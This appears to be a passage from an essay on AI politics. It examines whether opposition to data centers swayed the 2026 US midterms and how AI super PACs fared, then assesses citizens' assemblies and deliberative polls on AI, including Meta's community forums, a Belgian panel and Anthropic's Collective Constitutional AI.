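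Several post-election claims have this problem. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by then were "AI boosters". To show that this stance hurt them, Newsweek would need to compare that figure with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept similar seats. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026), a poll for the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters. But a party can lead on an issue without gaining votes from it, especially if the people who agree with the party were already its supporters.

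In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats opposed a data center in their community, compared with 62 percent of Republicans. This gap probably helps explain why most opponents voted Democratic. Most Republicans who opposed one still voted for their party.

There is also some evidence that the issue was ineffective in campaigns. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. It argues that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so opposing data centers no longer set a Democrat apart. Alternatively, candidates in harder districts may have been more likely to try the issue. Neither explanation supports the idea that data centers decided control of Congress.

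The local measures are clearer evidence of what voters thought, since people were voting on data centers rather than parties. The results don't show how many people changed their vote for Congress.

### What the super PACs bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favors light regulation and one national set of rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First favors stronger safeguards and gets significant backing from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

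AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). More than a quarter of that went to the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI developers, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

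Leading the Future defeated the candidate it targeted, but the winner, Lasher, did not oppose regulation and also campaigned on AI safety. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, and its candidate lost. The race is weak evidence that either side's money could change what voters in a safe Democratic seat wanted from AI policy.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on candidates in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline" during the race.

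Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but Republicans with pro-regulation money also lost, which suggests that party mattered more than AI policy. In October, before these results, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

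### Did business lose influence?

In Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, business loses influence as the public pays more attention to an issue. Data centers are a good test of the theory because public attention to them rose so quickly and many of the same officials were in office before and after the rise.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had recruited data centers and in 2025 presented the state as a global center for Google's data centers. In the summer of 2026, with an election approaching, he ordered regulators to hold up projects until they had made sure that data centers were not raising Texans' bills. He also promised to end a tax break worth more than $1 billion a year. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that Texas was the second state to pause construction, and quotes Abbott as saying that developers who had failed to work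 with state and local governments "dug their own graves". He still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to halt new approvals until the legislature acted.

Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, had also courted the industry. In August he stopped giving data centers priority for construction permits. To get a tax exemption, a developer would now have to plan to pay the full cost of its electricity, limit its water use and consult the community. His Republican opponent had been pressing him on the issue, so the electoral pressure came from both parties.

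This is close to what Culpepper would expect. It also fits his view that some subjects are typically salient, since opponents succeeded by tying AI to the cost of living.

The industry's loss of influence was clearest in town councils and governors' offices. In Washington, President Trump defended the industry (Levy, 2026, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand*), and Congress passed no general AI law before the election. Two days after the election, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). From January 2027, Democrats will run the committees that can issue those subpoenas, but a threat made so soon after an election is weak evidence that they will.

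State promises also have to become law. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that James Talarico, who won Texas's US Senate seat, wants to end the sales tax exemption for data centers. But the exemption is a state tax break, so a US senator has no vote on it. Hinojosa will need the support of the state legislature, where Democrats won the House but not the Senate. If public attention moves on before the details are settled, companies will again be among the few involved in settling them.

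### A veto over buildings

The strongest argument for data centers as a proxy is that ordinary people could see construction at the edge of town without an auditor's help and stop it within months. By contrast, the complaint about Europe's advertising auctions took 80 months to reach a judgment and did not stop the auctions. In Wilmington and elsewhere, residents overruled their own councils, a more direct form of control than almost anything else American law gives the public over AI.

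Opposing data centers may also have given voters a way to express a broader objection that they could not register elsewhere on the ballot. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent cited the facilities themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek event that voters were angry because "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control". Hardly any voters in Cygnal's poll said AI had driven their vote, but when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, they put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

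Officials cannot tell whether opponents of a data center object to its location or to AI development itself. In the CNBC poll, 55 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules, but only 29 percent would support a data center within ten miles of their home. Those who hold both views object to the location, so a council that refuses permission satisfies them completely. The refusal also satisfies a neighbor who wants AI development to stop, even though it does nothing to stop it.

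A data center also reveals little about the systems inside it. The same computers might train a frontier model, screen job applicants or store family photographs. A town can measure the noise and water use, but it learns nothing about whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities or what the results were. If the town rejects the data center, the company can build elsewhere and train the same model. Widespread refusals might slow the industry by making computing power scarcer, but they would slow careful developers as much as reckless ones.

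A company can also meet every demand made of it without changing its AI. Shapiro's conditions sensibly address the harms that neighbors can see. A developer that pays for its own power lines, recycles its cooling water and holds a town meeting has answered the neighbors' complaints, and may face less political pressure over everything else.

States could make a data center's tax exemption depend on how the AI company using the building tests its models and reports incidents. They already attach conditions to these exemptions, so the idea is plausible. But the owner of a data center often rents the computers or the space to other companies, and the tenants can change long after the permit is signed. The state would have to find out who was using the building and check what they reported, which requires specialists that states are already short of.

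## Citizens' assemblies on AI

Voters in Wilmington could reject a data center, but nobody asked them how companies should test AI models or what a chatbot may do with a private conversation. Governments and AI companies have begun to put such questions to mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot who study a subject and then give a judgment. They want to learn what people would think if they had the time and help that most voters lack.

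### How a mini-public works

The format owes much to the Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up in the mid-1980s. American health officials had been holding "consensus conferences", where panels of mainly doctors and scientists heard evidence about a treatment and agreed on advice. The Danish Board adopted these conferences but filled the panels with lay people. In 1987 its first panel studied genetic engineering in industry and farming, questioned experts in public and wrote a report. Parliament then left genetically modified animals out of a new research program, as the panel had wanted.

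The Board lost its state funding in 2012, as America's Office of Technology Assessment had in 1995, and became a private foundation. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) reports that the Board now helps run citizens' panels for the European Commission.

Early Danish panels had about 15 members, many of whom had answered newspaper advertisements. Organizers now usually draw lots, a method that *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes in a proposal to let such panels set terms for the use of personal data. A typical mini-public has five stages:

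1. Organizers invite a large random sample of the population. They then hold a second lottery among the volunteers, stratified so that the panel resembles the population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and education.
2. Members receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each option. An advisory committee, ideally with members who disagree with one another, checks the materials for balance.
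3. Members discuss the options in small groups, with a facilitator who keeps anyone from dominating, and agree on questions for the experts.
4. Experts with competing views answer those questions in front of everyone.
5. Members vote on recommendations or write a report.

James Fishkin, an American political scientist, changed the last stage when he developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s. Participants fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussions, and they don't have to agree on anything. The result is the difference between their first and second answers. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which uses such polls as a standard for judging how chatbots influence people, reports that average opinions often shift substantially and that participants' knowledge measurably increases.

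### A weekend on chatbots

The largest AI example with detailed results took place on October 28 and 29, 2023, when Meta and Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford University asked 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how AI chatbots should behave. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the participants met by video in 166 small groups, on a platform that used AI to help moderate. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials, which covered 38 proposals.

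*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how many participants correctly answered five questions about chatbots before and after the weekend. The table shows three of the questions and the average for all five.

| Correct answers, before and after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How AI chatbots work | 38% to 37% | 44% to 49% | 41% to 47% | 30% to 37% |
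| What it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" | 25% to 33% | 40% to 60% | 29% to 46% | 34% to 50% |
| What data language models learn from | 23% to 27% | 28% to 41% | 13% to 21% | 20% to 24% |
| Average of all five questions | 30% to 34% | 36% to 48% | 35% to 45% | 41% to 50% |

These gains are real but modest, given that the briefing materials contained every answer. After a weekend of study, more than six in ten American participants still could not identify an accurate description of how a chatbot works.

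Some of the participants' opinions changed more than their knowledge did. Before the discussions, 44 percent of the Americans favored letting a chatbot use someone's past conversations without telling them, and 36 percent opposed it. Afterwards, 34 percent were in favor and 52 percent against. Opposition also rose by 11 to 14 percentage points in the other three countries. Among the Americans, support for using past conversations if people know about it and can delete them rose from 67 to 78 percent. But the share of Americans who wanted a chatbot to identify itself as a bot in every reply fell from 34 to 19 percent, as more came to prefer periodic reminders or a single notice at registration.

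Other opinions hardly changed. Both before and after, about 37 percent of Americans thought informed users should be free to use chatbots however they like, including for romance.

The participants did not need to know how a language model works to decide whether a company should tell people what data it keeps. They could follow the trade-off between privacy and convenience, and many changed their minds after hearing the arguments. We can learn less from the forum about questions that depend on technical knowledge, such as how much testing is enough before a company releases a model.

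The figures also need some caution. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people to find participants, and fewer than one in ten completed the forum. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age and education, and consider them valid for each country's whole population. But weighting cannot correct for participants' interest in spending a weekend discussing chatbots. A control group of 1,108 people answered both questionnaires without taking part, which helps separate the forum's effect from other causes. But they had also said they were interested, so their answers cannot show what uninterested people would have thought. In Germany, the two groups differed on 13 of 36 proposals before the discussions began.

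### What Meta did with the answers

Broxmeyer (2024) announced in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that Meta had published the results and would hold a similar forum in more countries. In October 2024, Meta consulted 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. One guiding question was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences to users", which assumes that they should. In *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta concluded that the public in these countries broadly supported "a vision for personalized AI", which was also the company's own vision. Participants had attached conditions to their support, including transparency and control over what an agent remembers.

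In November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta in sponsoring a third forum on AI, where 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. Outside groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing materials. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if a person had to approve the final step. The lab announced another forum, with more companies, for later in 2026.

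Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists these findings but no change to a product. Meta's overview of the forums names only one change, a speech-detection tool for its virtual worlds, which followed an earlier forum on harassment there. Meta says findings can take time to influence decisions. A company may well act on advice without announcing it, but then outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

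The 2023 forum also benefited its sponsor, an AI company, whatever the company did with the recommendations. The share of participants who had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, and more people in every country came to think that AI had a positive impact. Familiarity often reduces fear, so these changes don't show that the briefing was biased.

### Sixty Belgians

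The Belgian government held a citizens' panel on AI while it chaired meetings of EU governments in the first half of 2024. It sent 16,200 letters to randomly selected addresses, half of them to people in less favorable socioeconomic circumstances, because they volunteer less often. About 7 percent signed up, and the organizers chose 60 of these volunteers. Each received €320, and parents could get child care. Only three dropped out over the three weekends. Even so, 47 percent of the panel had a higher education, above the target of 41 percent.

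Members tried out 15 AI applications, chose their own subtopics and questioned experts. The organizers left out explanations of how AI works, arguing that the members' expertise was "social and human, not technological". They measured members' attitudes on a scale from 1 to 5 but did not test their knowledge. The Belgian Presidency's report on the panel, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), records that average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8, worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5.

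Without a control group, it is hard to know what caused these changes. Petit and Oleart, who attended all three weekends, explain them by the way the panel was run. They report that most of the 40 or more experts came from universities, consulting and business, while trade unions and digital-rights groups were absent. Members were quite critical of AI at first, and the organizers changed their choice of speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. A Microsoft employee also sat on the oversight committee. Petit and Oleart call the result "citizenwashing", in which a government uses a panel to make an existing policy look like the public's choice.

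Their account of how the panel ran is detailed and worrying, although they could follow only the French-speaking small groups. Their claim that the panel's conclusions matched existing policy is less convincing. The panel did want Europe to invest in AI and compete with other powers, but its report also described AI monopolies as a possible danger to democracy and suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining. In a press release, the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union acknowledged that the citizens' concerns differed somewhat from the EU's AI Act, especially on deepfakes and the environment.

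The panel first met two months after negotiators had agreed on the Act, too late to influence it. The government instead wanted the panel to inspire the EU's priorities for the next five years. It asked members for a "vision" rather than recommendations, partly because specific advice on AI might quickly become obsolete. At the end, an official promised to pass their work on to politicians. But without specific recommendations to accept, reject or visibly ignore, ministers could welcome the vision and do nothing about it.

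### A model trained on the public's principles

One experiment used participants' answers directly to train an AI system. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model learns to use when judging and improving its own answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 Americans to help write an alternative constitution. The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and region.

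*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, in which participants voted on statements about how an AI should behave, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or irrelevant, 275 remained.

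A plain majority vote could have let a large group impose its principles on a smaller one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticizes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the researchers had tried to guard against this. Software sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

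Suppose group A contains two-thirds of the participants. If 95 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B agree with a statement, about 77 percent of all participants support it, but its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, below the researchers' cutoff of about 0.72. A statement that 86 percent of each group supported would have passed, with a score of 0.74. The method protects a minority only if its members vote alike on enough statements for the software to identify them as a group.

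The researchers then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The first showed less social bias on a standard test and did as well as the second in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully either model followed its principles.

This was a survey in which people could write some of the questions, not a full mini-public. Participants had no briefing, experts or discussion, and the survey did not measure whether anyone learned anything or changed their mind. It also screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable, but it excluded the people whose lack of knowledge makes democratic oversight difficult.

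Anthropic used a small part of the result. In March 2024 it announced that it had added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. That is a more definite outcome than Meta or the Belgian government has reported, but Anthropic alone decided which principle to adopt.

### The people who were not in the room

These experiments are good evidence that a few hundred ordinary citizens, given time and help, can weigh choices about AI. That is closer to Dewey's hopes for public inquiry than to Lippmann's picture of the citizen as a sleepy spectator. But the experiments do not make the rest of the public more attentive. Among American participants, opposition to the secret use of past conversations rose from 36 percent to 52 percent after a weekend spent on such questions. The earlier figure is the better guide for a politician who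 wants to know how voters will react tomorrow.

*Agora* (2026) starts from the problem that assemblies reach only a small fraction of the public. It presents a program for practicing deliberation with AI characters based on interviews with real people. The organizers of the Belgian assembly invited the press every weekend, but very few journalists came. The members wrote that this surprised them, and asked for a large campaign to inform other citizens about AI.

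People who never attend a panel could still use its advice as an information shortcut. A voter might follow the advice because 60 people with no stake in the industry had studied the question. The voter would need to have heard of the panel and, in Lupia and McCubbins's terms, to believe that it knows enough and shares the public's interests.

Some evidence suggests that this can work. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia asked an assembly of 160 citizens, nearly all chosen by lot, to recommend a voting system, and put their proposal to a referendum the next year. Fred Cutler and colleagues surveyed voters during the campaign and found that those who knew about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. The proposal won almost 58 percent of the vote, just short of the 60 percent it needed. In a second referendum in 2009, support fell to 39 percent. None of the AI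 panels led to a public vote, so other citizens had much less reason to notice them.

Using AI to run larger panels may reduce public trust. In a representative survey, *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion, and expected it to be worse, if AI helped run it. Attitudes to AI also affected who was willing to take part. This is a particular problem for a panel about AI, because the people who distrust the technology most may stay away.

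### Who sets the question

The sponsors of all these exercises decided what participants would discuss. Meta asked how chatbots should behave, but not whether it should build them. Belgium asked about the "further evolution and development" of AI, which left little room to argue for less of it. In 2023 the European Commission asked 150 citizens how to develop "desirable and fair virtual worlds". Petit and Oleart report that in the final working session, one member was still asking what the metaverse was.

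Sponsors have to narrow the agenda somewhat, because a panel with no limits on its discussion may not reach any decisions. They could at least include "do not do this" among the options, let critics help choose the experts, and publish a record of who asked for which changes to the briefing. They could also pick questions that a legislature is about to decide. In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covers automated decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing (*A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). A Swiss assembly met for four days the same year and addressed its proposals to political authorities. Its organizer, the EPFL AI Center, had first surveyed the population of French-speaking Switzerland, so readers could compare the panel's views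 with those of people who had not deliberated.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects even to well-run mini-publics. She argues that if a panel's decision is binding, everyone else has to defer blindly to people they did not choose. In a passage that Petit and Oleart quote, she writes that "empowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many." Her argument is strong against letting a panel make law, but much weaker against a panel that advises a parliament, because voters can still remove the legislators who accept or reject the advice. The thirteen experts who drafted the EU's code of practice also settled questions of value for everyone else, and a citizens' panel could have given the Parliament a second opinion on those questions.

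### Advice that someone has to answer

An advisory panel is easy to ignore, however. The best-documented warning comes from Decide Madrid, a website where any resident could propose a policy to the city. In its first seven years, more than 460,000 people opened accounts and submitted over 28,000 proposals, and the city enacted one of them. Beth Noveck, New Jersey's chief AI strategist, reported these figures to a US House subcommittee in December 2025 in her testimony, *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*.

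Noveck blames the design. Residents could easily make suggestions but had almost no way to get a decision on them. A proposal needed the support of 1 percent of the population, or around 30,000 people, and a final decision then took more than a year. If every account holder had supported ten proposals, and that support had been spread evenly, each proposal would have had about 164 supporters. Popular ideas would have received far more, but hardly any could have reached the threshold.

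Decide Madrid was open to everyone, so it was not a mini-public. A panel concentrates on one subject, which avoids the flood of proposals Decide Madrid received, but its recommendations can also be ignored if nobody is obliged to respond. Noveck warns more generally against "conversation without consequences", which may produce goodwill or headlines but little that an institution can use.

Brazil's Senate, by contrast, lets citizens submit questions for witnesses at committee hearings. Staff sort the questions and pass the most relevant to the chair, who decides which to use. Noveck reports that in 2024 people submitted 69,000 questions for 440 hearings, and senators responded to about 90 percent. Answering a question commits a senator to much less than adopting a policy, so the two success rates are not comparable. But the Brazilian system gets questions to someone who can put them to a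 witness, when that person needs them.

Some legislatures have gone further and bound themselves to respond to mini-publics. In 2019 the parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community created a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot, which picks subjects and convenes assemblies to study them. Members of parliament and the responsible minister must discuss each assembly's recommendations with it and give reasons for any they reject. A 2017 Mongolian law requires a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution.

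A duty to give reasons gives the panel, journalists and voters something specific to dispute, though the legislature can still say no. The sponsors of the AI panels accepted no comparable duty. A state that already requires frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks could also require them to answer a citizens' panel on how much risk those frameworks allow. A developer could still refuse to change anything, but it would have to explain why in public.
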